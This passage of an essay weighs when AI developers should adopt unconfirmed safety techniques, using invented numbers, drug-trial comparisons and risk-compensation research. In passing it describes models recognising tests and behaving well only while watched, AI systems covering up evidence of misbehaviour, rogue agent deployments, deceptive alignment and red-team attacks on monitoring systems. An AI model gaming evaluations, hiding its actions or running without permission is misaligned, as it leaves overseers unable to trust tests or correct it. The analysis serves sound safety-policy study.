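At 40% confidence, the developer is only just above the upper threshold. A developer that thinks 10% of new techniques work would be 23% confident after the rival's publication and should wait, while one that thinks half of them work would be 73% confident and should adopt. Since nobody knows the true share of new techniques that work, developers could reasonably disagree about this case.

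### When the developer can change its mind

Suppose instead that the drawbacks amount to 1 point a year and end when the developer drops the technique. A program that reads a model's answers is one example, because it uses computing power only while it is on.

The developer can now adopt the technique immediately and commission a perfect three-month test at the same time. If the technique works, the developer gains 5 − 1 = 4 points over the year. If it doesn't, they drop it after three months, having lost 0.25. The expected value is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.45 points. Waiting for the result before adopting gives a 40% chance of nine months' net benefit, worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. Adopting early is therefore worth 0.25 points more, and the developer learns the same from the test either way.

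Testing during use would not have helped with the one-off cost, because the developer would have spent the money before the test showed that the technique was useless, and could not have recovered it by dropping the technique.

Waiting for independent confirmation has value only if the result could change the decision and early adoption is hard to undo. In *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2024) observe that in models where people can reverse their choices, the prospect of learning always makes it worth trying more than they otherwise would.

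Even a technique that is easy to reverse is worth adopting only if its expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks. During the three-month test, the technique is expected to reduce risk by 2 points a year, and its drawbacks are equivalent to 1 point a year, so using it is worthwhile. If the developer were less than 20% confident that the technique works, the drawbacks would outweigh the expected reduction, and the developer would do better to leave it off until the result arrived.

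A training method is harder to drop than a monitoring program, and customers may come to depend on the model trained with it. Keeping a copy of the model without that training takes some resources, but it makes the decision reversible. A copy can't undo harm that has already happened, which matters if the technique might make the model more dangerous rather than merely fail to help.

### Running without the technique or holding back the release

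All these calculations assume that the company's model stays in use with its existing safeguards during the test. The company could instead keep the model off the market until it has the result. People call both waiting, but the burden falls on different people in each case.

If the model stays in use during the delay, the people the technique would have protected bear the risk of waiting. If the yearly risk is 10%, the risk over three months is about 2.5%, and a working technique would have halved it. Users do keep a product they value, the existing safeguards protect them as well as before, and they lose nothing by waiting if the technique turns out to be useless. But the company knows of a plausible way to reduce harm and is choosing not to use it yet.

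Delaying the release prevents any harm from public use during the delay, but users lose the model's whole benefit for that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how valuable the model is. Suppose a year of use is worth as much to its users as avoiding 20 points of risk (another invented figure). At a risk of 10%, releasing the model then has a net benefit of 10 points over the year, and a three-month delay loses a quarter of that, or 2.5 points. In that case, the company should release the model and test the technique separately.

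If a year of use is worth only 8 points, the model does more harm than good without the technique. Releasing it now with the untested technique gives an expected loss of 1 point, because the average risk is still 8% and adopting the technique lowers the value further. Holding the model back for a perfect three-month test and releasing it only if the technique passes gives an expected gain of 0.5 points. The case for holding back is strong when the model is safe enough to release only if the technique works.

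Delaying a release may prevent less harm than it seems to. Customers can turn to a competitor's model or keep using an older one, and either could be more dangerous. Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from internal use with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One worry was rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate without their developer's permission. The evaluators expected these to become plausibly much more robust within months. A company that holds back a model to protect the public should therefore also limit what its own staff do with it.

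Competition gives every company a reason to exaggerate the harm of delay. A developer that says delay would send its customers to a less careful competitor may be right, but it would say the same if it only wanted the revenue.

### Drugs for deadly and milder diseases

For decades, drug regulators have weighed the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work against the risk of rejecting one that does. The usual trial design gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

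Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm overall for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They began by putting a cost on each error. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they rated at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with their disease, whose severity they estimated as

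severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each quantity is a rate per 100,000 people. Years lived with disability count for more when the disability is worse, and the estimate reflects the treatments patients already have.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted harm during the trial itself. Participants may take a useless drug with side effects, and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. They assumed that a drug had a 50% chance of working, then found the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total expected harm.

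| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, the best policy would approve more than a quarter of ineffective drugs. The disease is about ten times as bad as the side effects, so patients lose far more when a regulator rejects a good drug than when it approves a bad one. The best trial is also less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, because delay leads to more deaths. For diabetes and prostate cancer, the standard policy of approving 2.5% of ineffective drugs is too lenient.

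The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reports ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, and reaches the same conclusion. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, since they depend on assuming the same harm from side effects for every drug and a particular size of benefit.

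An AI developer can apply the same reasoning. If its model often deceives users and no existing safeguard helps much, it should accept weaker evidence for a technique that is unlikely to do damage. If its safeguards already work well, it should ask for stronger evidence, because it has less to gain and more to lose. But a developer that adopts a doubtful technique, or delays a good one, takes the risk for people who mostly have no say, whereas a patient with pancreatic cancer can decide to take a risk with their own body.

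The history of steroid treatment before premature birth shows how much harm slow adoption can do. Babies born early often die because their lungs are not ready. In 1972 Liggins and Howie published a controlled trial from New Zealand in which they gave the steroid betamethasone to women likely to deliver early. In the treated group 3.2% of the babies died soon after birth, compared with 15.0% in the control group. In 1990 Crowley, Chalmers and Keirse pooled a dozen trials and found a clear reduction in deaths. Yet in 1994, when a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended the treatment, most eligible American women were still not getting it.

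The steroid case is a poor argument for skipping independent tests. Many of the babies died because doctors kept hesitating after other teams had confirmed that the treatment worked. McCardle's upper threshold is meant to prevent such hesitation. A developer that decides to wait should write down beforehand which result would be enough for it to adopt the technique.

### What outside testers can deliver

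In the example, waiting three months for the 90/10 test isn't worth it, but waiting three weeks would be worth about 1.28 points, comfortably more than adopting now. The decision therefore depends heavily on how fast outsiders can run the test.

Some independent tests of safety techniques take only weeks, well within the break-even delay. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished a three-week attack on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, and found new vulnerabilities there. Such a test can show that a monitor misses certain attacks, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the monitor prevents overall, which the developer also needs to know.

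Broader reviews take longer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report received two external reviews from METR, on 20 October and 5 November. A review of part of the February report came out in May. If testing the rival's technique took as long, it would use up most or all of the time the developer can wait.

Testers' capacity has grown. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, and it published pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Still, only a handful of organisations do this work, and they have many models, company reports and incidents to examine, so a developer with one new training method may have to wait its turn.

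Access is another limit. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics found the scheme much narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to internal messages may not matter much for testing one training method, because a tester mainly needs the model with and without the training and someone who can explain how the company trained it.

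The public may also see little of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is legitimate, since publishing such details could itself increase risk, but other developers still have to take the evaluators' word for much of what they found.

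Government testers have had problems too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Money or access can't fix every problem. Some evaluators told Huo and Inskeep (2026), in *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures*, that the science lags behind what people ask of it.

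Waiting for an outside test is also useless if the developer would go ahead whatever the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It found no public record of a specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Such a response could be a change to the model or a new safeguard that the company credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without disclosing it, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower.

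### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, can mislead an outside tester in either direction.

A training method might teach a model to recognize tests without making it more honest. The model would behave well during the test and deceive users as often as before, so a useless technique would pass. If this raised the share of useless techniques that pass from 10% to 40%, a pass would raise the developer's confidence that the technique works from 40% to only 60%, instead of 86%. Waiting three months would then be worth 0.36 × 3.75 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.75 points. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the result arrived within about six weeks.

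The opposite error occurs if the model recognised the test before anyone applied the technique. The treated and untreated versions both behave well during the test and score close to zero for lying, so their scores barely differ even if the technique would have reduced lying in ordinary use. The tester reports no effect, and the developer rejects a technique that would have helped its users.

Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work, or study records of what the model did in real use. Convincing scenarios take time to build, so a more trustworthy test may mean a longer wait. Records of real use are a reliable alternative only if they are complete. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record AI activity as carefully as critical security systems.

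### Results that expire

A test result can also go out of date before the developer gets much use from it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI research and development. A developer that waits several months for a result may by then be using a more capable model than the one the outsiders tested.

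Another way to track progress is by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated how fast time horizons double, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain. The check relied on the original data, so it would not have caught every flaw in them, and it could not rule out one possible selection bias among the people who did the hardest tasks.

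A safety technique may still work on a more capable model, but a test on an older model is weaker evidence about the new one. This is particularly true for deception, since a more capable model may find ways to mislead people that its predecessor could not. Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure, so testers have to replace their tests as well as repeat them.

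Adopting a technique is worth less when the model will soon be replaced. Suppose the company will replace its model after six months and would incur the one-off cost again for the next one. Adopting now then has an expected benefit of 1.0 point and a cost of 1.0, for a net value of zero, while waiting three months for a perfect test has a net value of 0.1. Once the model has less than 2.4 months of use left, even a technique that is certain to work would provide less benefit than its cost, so a test result can matter only for the model's successor.

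In Ulu and Smith's version with a changing technology, the buyer's estimate may keep changing no matter how much evidence comes in. A developer in that position is better off repeating a short test on each new model than commissioning one long study. It can also ask testers to try the technique on several models of increasing ability. If the effect shrinks steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, it may be weaker still in the next generation, which nobody can test yet.

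### Who pays for the test

A published test result is useful to every developer considering the technique, but whoever commissions the test pays for it. In the example, a perfect three-month test is worth 0.1 points to one developer, who won't pay for it if it costs the equivalent of 0.2 points. Three developers facing the same choice would gain 0.3 points in total, so the test is worth running, but each would prefer that another pay. If all three wait for someone else to pay, nobody learns whether the technique works.

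Laiho and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which the evidence comes from use. Many small adopters each choose when to take up a technology, and those who have adopted it continually produce public evidence about how well it works. Each adopter considers what it could learn by waiting but ignores what others could learn if it adopted earlier. Adoption and learning are therefore slower than is best for the group. The gap is especially large when people could learn quickly, because that is when early adopters would provide the most useful information.

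AI development has a few large companies rather than many small adopters, which should weaken the temptation to wait for others to test a technique. A company with many models and products can reuse its own test results, so it captures more of their value. Results may also fail to transfer between companies that train their models differently, which gives each developer less reason to wait for another's test but also means that more tests are needed.

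*Uncertainty, Competition, and the Adoption of New Technology* (Mamer and McCardle, 1987) extends the two-threshold model to firms that must guess what a competitor will do, which they cannot learn by testing the technology. If the competitor's adoption would reduce the value of the firm's own, both thresholds rise and the firm becomes less likely to adopt. If it would increase that value, both fall. For example, a company that wants to advertise the most honest chatbot gains less from a training technique once its rivals use it too, whereas companies that share the work of maintaining a monitoring tool each gain more when others join.

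Developers could agree in advance to split the cost of a test and publish the result, whatever it is. A tester with its own funding can also run tests that no single company would pay for, though it still needs a developer to provide versions of the model with and without the technique. The first developer to provide them gives up staff time and some secrecy, while its competitors learn the result without contributing anything.

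## How a new technique can push out other safeguards

In the calculations about waiting, the developer adds the rival's technique to its existing safeguards. Using it to replace one of them is much riskier. In the invented example, ignoring the cost of adoption, adding the technique lowers the expected yearly risk from 10% to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. Replacing a safeguard with it raises the expected risk to 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%.

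### Adding and replacing

If p is the chance that the technique works, the expected risk in percent is 10 − 5p after adding it and 20 − 12p after using it as a replacement. Adding it lowers the risk whenever p is above zero, but using it as a replacement lowers the risk only if p is above 10/12, or about 83%.

| Evidence the developer has | Confidence that the technique works | Expected risk if added | Expected risk if it replaces a safeguard |
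|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's publication | 40% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| A pass on a repeat of the rival's flawed test | 46% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| A pass on the independent 90/10 test | 86% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Certainty | 100% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Even if the new technique passes the independent test, replacing the old safeguard with it would barely lower the yearly risk, from 10% to 9.7%. Adding the technique while keeping the old safeguard is safer than replacing at every level of confidence, so the only reason to replace is what the company saves by dropping the old safeguard. That saving would have to justify a yearly risk 7.2 points higher than adding would give at 40% confidence, and 4 points higher at 86%.

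A company can also add the technique now and drop the older safeguard later. Suppose the chance that it does so soon after adoption is the same whether or not the technique works. If that chance is above 28%, the expected risk is higher than the original 10%, and the company would be safer refusing the technique.

A new technique can push out other safeguards without anyone deciding to swap one for another, because safeguards compete for the same staff, computing power and goodwill. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a developer as weighing safety against usefulness. Such a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. If the rival's training makes the model worse at following instructions, as the automated researchers' methods did, managers may want to recover the lost usefulness elsewhere, for instance by loosening the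 program that checks answers. Redwood Research cautions that lost usefulness is only one factor in whether a safety measure is politically feasible, and perhaps not the main one.

### Routes to false assurance

A company may also drop a safeguard because it wrongly believes the danger has passed. Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work can create this false assurance, and suggest a possible fourth.

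People can misjudge whether training succeeded. In one early experiment, a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that its developer will deploy it. Guest and colleagues called this hypothetical in 2023. Developers can also misjudge the risk of misuse. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after online trolls got it to post abusive messages.

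A technique may also work on current systems but fail on later ones. Society then concludes that AI is safe when the risk is only temporarily low, and doesn't prepare for more capable systems. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public in 2023. Microsoft could probably have prevented the worst of this with existing training methods, but Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that it didn't, because the episode made people aware of the problem without doing much harm. This argument holds only if people draw the right lesson from a visible failure, and the next failure may not be as mild. A developer could get much of the same benefit by fixing the model and publishing how it behaved before the fix.

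Some developers may do safety work mainly for appearance, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing. It can improve a company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts, and work that only looks helpful may cost less than work that actually helps. Guest and colleagues suggest that outside experts, perhaps commissioned by governments, assess companies' safety claims and publish their conclusions. The experts should also be willing to praise good work by companies they otherwise distrust, so that those companies have a reason to do it.

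A possible fourth route is that people mistake a partial fix for a complete one. A developer might train a model not to give advice on using viruses as weapons and overlook that it still gives advice on other pathogens. Similarly, the rival's training might stop a model from stating falsehoods but not from misleading users by omission.

### The dangerous valley

A developer can respond to a safety technique in a harmful way even if it knows the risk exactly. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't release a very unsafe model because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and a very safe model does little harm when released. Releasing a model at some safety levels between these two is good for the developer but bad for everyone else.

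A separate invented example, about an unreleased model, shows how this happens. Releasing the model is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society as a whole. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 for the developer and 500 for society. The developer gains from release if the risk of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20%, while society gains only if it is below 10/500, or 2%.

| If the developer releases the model | Risk of catastrophe | Value to the developer | Value to society |
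|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 30% | −5 | −140 |
| With a technique that works | 10% | +5 | −40 |
| With a technique that does nothing | 30% | −5 | −140 |
| With a much better technique | 1% | +9.5 | +5 |

Without the technique, the developer withholds the model and everyone gets zero. If the technique cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer releases the model and society loses 40. If the technique does nothing but the developer believes it works, society loses 140.

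A developer that is 40% confident in the technique would estimate the risk at 22% and hold the model back, because it would release the model only if its confidence were above 50%. If the technique passed the independent 90/10 test, the developer's confidence would rise to 86% and its risk estimate would fall to about 13%, so it would release the model, at an expected loss to society of 54. Better evidence therefore doesn't solve this problem, and in this case it makes the harmful release more likely.

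The solution has to change who bears the loss or who makes the decision. A developer that had to pay the full 500 by law would want the risk below 2% before releasing the model. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and a "windfall clause" under which developers share profits above some very high level, so that they keep less of the gain from a gamble. They also want to limit how many companies can gamble this way, for example by protecting models from theft.

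The valley matters only when the technique changes the decision to release. If the risk had been 15% without the technique, the developer would have released the model anyway, and cutting the risk to 5% would have reduced society's loss from 65 to 15. The size of the valley also depends on how far the developer's interests differ from society's. If the release were worth 100 to society, because users gained much more than they paid, both the developer and society would accept a risk of up to 20% and there would be no valley. Developers often argue that their products have benefits this large, and for many ordinary uses they may be right.

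### How competition can absorb a safety gain

When several developers are racing, each can respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this in a 2022 working paper on the tradeoff between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

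In the model, a company can make its system more capable by accepting a higher risk of disaster. Each level of performance has a maximum level of safety. A breakthrough raises that maximum, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But the company and its rivals can now also reach higher performance at the old level of risk.

A simplified contest, again with invented numbers, shows why companies might use up the whole gain. Two equal companies compete for one prize. Each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and the winner collects the prize only if its own system causes no disaster. Each unit of performance adds 1 percentage point to a system's risk of disaster. If each company makes its best choice given the other's, each settles at about 33 units of performance and a 33% risk.

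When both companies are at 33 units, raising performance by 1% increases a company's chance of winning from 50% to 50.25% and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 66.7% to 66.3%. Both are relative changes of about half a percent, so they cancel and neither company has a reason to go further. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit, the risk at 33 units falls to 17%, and another step forward increases the chance of winning proportionally more than it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster. Both companies keep raising performance until the risk is back at 33%, now with 67 units each, and neither has gained on the other. A company without a rival would win the prize anyway and have no reason to take the risk.

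The result changes if performance has a limit. If no company can build a system with more than 20 units, whatever risk it accepts, both companies start at the limit with a 20% risk. Halving the risk per unit then cuts the risk to 10%, because neither can use the gain to raise performance. With a limit of 50 units, the companies would start at 33 units. If a breakthrough cut the risk per unit by up to a third, they would use the whole gain to raise performance, leaving the risk unchanged. A larger breakthrough would take them to the limit, and the rest of the gain would reduce the risk.

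Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Cautious companies can offset the added safety by speeding up, but careless companies are already going as fast as they can. The conclusion is weaker if the research also helps companies build more capable systems, because careless companies could then go faster too.

The modellers think a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase the total risk in practice. In their model, this happens only if the improvement applies equally at every level of performance and performance determines the winner according to one particular formula. Real techniques will often not meet the first condition. For instance, the rival's training may work well on simple chatbots but less well on agents that work for hours.

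*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. In their model, when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer leads competitors to take more risks, which reduces or even reverses the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), study two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if that risk is low and do not race if it is high. A technique that made disaster seem unlikely could therefore remove their reason to slow down.

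Companies also have less reason to sacrifice safety when customers can see it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that isn't both capable and safe. Customers can't easily tell whether a chatbot is misleading them, so this incentive is a weak protection against deception.

### When one developer compensates on its own

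Competition isn't necessary for a safety gain to backfire. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy. The laboratory maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here C is the system's capability, S is the amount of safety work, and e^(−C/S) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The number k is how much the laboratory prefers having no system to a catastrophe. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, or not to deploy if S is below k.

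The table uses k = 1 and assumes that capability can't go above 3.

| Safety work | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Safety work at first makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the laboratory to deploy something it would otherwise have held back. Once the laboratory has little to gain from deploying more recklessly, further safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. After flying became common, further safety improvements saved lives, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

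This helps explain why the models differ on whether risk rises overall. A net rise is most plausible when a company deploys a dangerous system that it would not have deployed without the technique, as in the dangerous valley. It is much less plausible among companies that have already deployed such systems and are competing hard.

A commenter on the essay objected that AI developers are not holding back much, so safety work has little restraint to undo. The essayist largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large dangers. The commenter also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, making one unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. A company can hold nothing back in one market and still be cautious in another. The developer in the running example may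 already sell its chatbot to everyone who wants it while refusing to let it advise hospital patients, and a supposed cure for deception could change only the second decision.

### Compensating for a gain that doesn't exist

All these models assume that the technique works. When nobody has confirmed this, companies may take more risk because they believe in a safety benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose both companies in the two-company contest are sure that a useless technique has halved the risk per unit of performance. Each doubles its performance to 67 units, and the true risk rises from 33% to 67%.

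An accurate estimate of the odds doesn't fully protect the companies. If both correctly give the technique a 40% chance of working, they will raise performance to about 42 units. The risk is then 21% if the technique works and 42% if it doesn't, which averages to the original 33%. They avoid the increase to 42% only if they act as though the technique doesn't work until someone has confirmed that it does. Companies already at a 20-unit limit can't raise performance whatever they believe, so a useless technique leaves their risk at 20%.

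The essay on risk compensation also points out that people compensate less for safety work when they underestimate its effectiveness, so describing a technique modestly is itself a small safety measure.

### Evidence from roads and medicine

Risk compensation is easy to model, but researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of it happens. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He estimated that safer cars had saved some occupants, but that drivers had become more reckless and killed more pedestrians.

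Later work on seat belts found less compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Belt use reduced road deaths overall, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s did find strong compensation. Part of a fleet had anti-lock brakes, which help drivers keep control when braking hard. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest, and their drivers drove more aggressively. One explanation is that drivers notice their brakes every time they use them and can use the improvement to finish journeys sooner, whereas a seat belt does nothing they can feel until a crash.

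According to *notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for large risk compensation is apparently strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while an ordinary driver saves only a few minutes. This fits the theory that compensation is greatest where people hold back a lot and competition rewards risk. AI developers also face competition that rewards risk, so the seat-belt results may understate how strongly they will react.

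Some evidence from medicine suggests that a new safeguard does not always make people less careful. Some parents feared that vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would encourage them to have sex earlier. Bednarczyk and colleagues (2012) followed the medical records of 1,398 American girls for up to three years from age 11 or 12. Vaccinated girls did not have significantly higher rates of pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections, or related testing and counseling than the others.

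Research on drugs that prevent HIV infection shows how much belief in a safeguard matters. In the iPrEx trial, which began in 2007, men and transgender women took either a drug or a placebo without knowing which. Participants who thought they had the drug did not take more sexual risks than those who thought they had the placebo. Nobody knew yet whether the drug worked, and the trial's staff advised all participants to use condoms.

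People behaved differently once the drug was known to work. Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney as use of the drug spread. Among those with casual partners, the share who always used condoms fell from 46% in 2013 to 31% in 2017. The drug had displaced condoms, including among some men who were not taking it. But it was very effective, and new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men in New South Wales fell by about a quarter in the year after a rapid rollout there. If the drug had not worked, the same fall in condom use would have spread HIV.

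Surf Wiki's encyclopedia article *Risk compensation* describes the effect as usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure. The seat-belt and HIV results support that judgement for measures that work. But if a technique does not work, even a small amount of compensation makes people less safe.

### An experiment with an AI race

Most of this evidence concerns individuals protecting themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of AI companies. Participants recruited online were paired as rival firms. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a large bonus. The winner could then lose everything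 in a setback, with a probability equal to a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds they had played unsafely.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, while the competition stayed the same, so the experiment tests whether people take more risks when a race is less dangerous. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

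This suggests some compensation, but not nearly enough to cancel the gain. Under the 60% maximum, a player who was unsafe 56% of the time faced a setback risk of about 34% on winning. Under the 10% maximum, the risk would have been 5.6% with the same behaviour. Players were instead unsafe 64% of the time, which raised the risk to 6.4%, so compensation reversed less than one percentage point of a 28-point reduction.

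Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which did not differ, and added the 10% group later. That group also had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for this. The game also prevented players from going faster than 1.5 steps, and this kind of built-in limit restricts compensation.

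The opponent's behaviour affected players' choices more than the size of the risk did. Players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. If this carries over to companies, one developer that takes more risk because it trusts a technique could lead others to take more risk too, including some that never adopted the technique. However, the players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show how developers behave when most of the harm would fall on other people.

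### A case at OpenAI

A company can switch off an internal monitor without telling anyone, so the public record probably misses most cases of displacement at AI developers. One documented case comes from OpenAI, which had restricted how its models could respond following reports that people in mental health crises had harmed themselves or others after using ChatGPT. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would loosen the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

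OpenAI was relaxing one safeguard because it trusted another. Keegan noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that the company had announced a 120-day plan for new protections just over a month earlier. OpenAI itself judged that the new tools worked well enough, though it had built them and stood to gain from a more popular product.

The decision may still have been reasonable. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person* reported Altman's view that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less helpful to many people. A tool that recognises users in distress could protect them better than a rule that applies to everyone. But in the running example, replacing an old safeguard with a new one lowers risk only if the developer is more than 83% confident in the new one. OpenAI's threshold could be higher or lower, depending on how much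 protection the old restrictions gave.

OpenAI makes some of its protections depend on how old the user seems to be. In August 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version with stronger safeguards, which OpenAI automatically gives to anyone its system estimates to be under 18. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult doesn't get that version unless they give their real age. Such a mistake can do more harm the more freedom OpenAI allows adults.

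## When cheap partial defences add up

Adding the rival's technique is safer than replacing an older safeguard with it. By the same reasoning, a company might add every cheap technique it can find, even ones that probably don't work, since each might catch failures that the others miss.

### The case for more layers

In the invented example, adding the rival's technique lowers the expected yearly risk from 10% to 8%. Suppose four other developers offer similar techniques, each with a 40% chance of working, and each technique that works halves the remaining risk.

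| Techniques added | Expected risk if each works or fails separately | Expected risk if all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Two | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Three | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Four | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Five | 3.3% | 6.1% |

If the techniques work or fail independently, five of them remove two-thirds of the expected risk, even though each one is more likely to be useless than not. The drawbacks of adopting each technique are as bad as 1 point of risk, so the developer should stop at four, because the fourth lowers the risk by slightly more than 1 point and the fifth by only 0.8.

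The last column applies if the techniques share a weakness, for instance because their inventors all relied on the same flawed test. There is then a 60% chance that all five do nothing. Only the first is clearly worth adding, because the second lowers the expected risk by 1 point but has drawbacks equivalent to 1 point.

Engineers call this approach defence in depth: they arrange several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

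P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* shows how much this rule matters by comparing a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together only once in ten billion times. But if they are perfectly correlated, so that one fails exactly when the others do, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique fails.

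### How layers come to fail together

Correlated failure is the tendency of two or more safeguards to fail in the same situations. It can happen without any direct link between the safeguards, because some situations are hard for all of them.

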